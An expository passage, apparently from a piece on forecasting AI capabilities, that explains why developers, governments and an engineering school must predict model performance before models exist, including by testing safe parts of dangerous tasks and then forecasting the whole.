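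Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a company deciding what safeguards to prepare for its next model has to rely on a forecast, as does a government drafting a rule that will take effect in two years.

Some tasks are too dangerous to test in full. Developers and governments want to know whether a model could help with a biological weapon or break into a working hospital network, but a realistic test might cause the harm it was meant to prevent. They can instead measure parts of the task safely, for example by having the model look for flaws in software on an isolated computer, and then forecast its performance on the whole task. The list of routes matters most for these tasks because overlooking one could leave people without protection, whereas on a rotation test the same mistake would only worsen the forecaster's Brier score.

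Some decisions must be made long before the relevant models exist. For example, an engineering school may be choosing a spatial test that students will take at home, unsupervised, for the next three years. The school could run today's models on the test in an afternoon, but it needs to know whether any model available to students during those three years will pass. The list of the test's demands will stay useful longer than today's scores. Prunty and colleagues argue that what a job requires changes far more slowly than what AI can do, and the demands of a fixed test don't change at all. The school can keep its list, repeat the small tests whenever a major model comes out, and move the exam to a supervised room once a model starts to read the drawings reliably.
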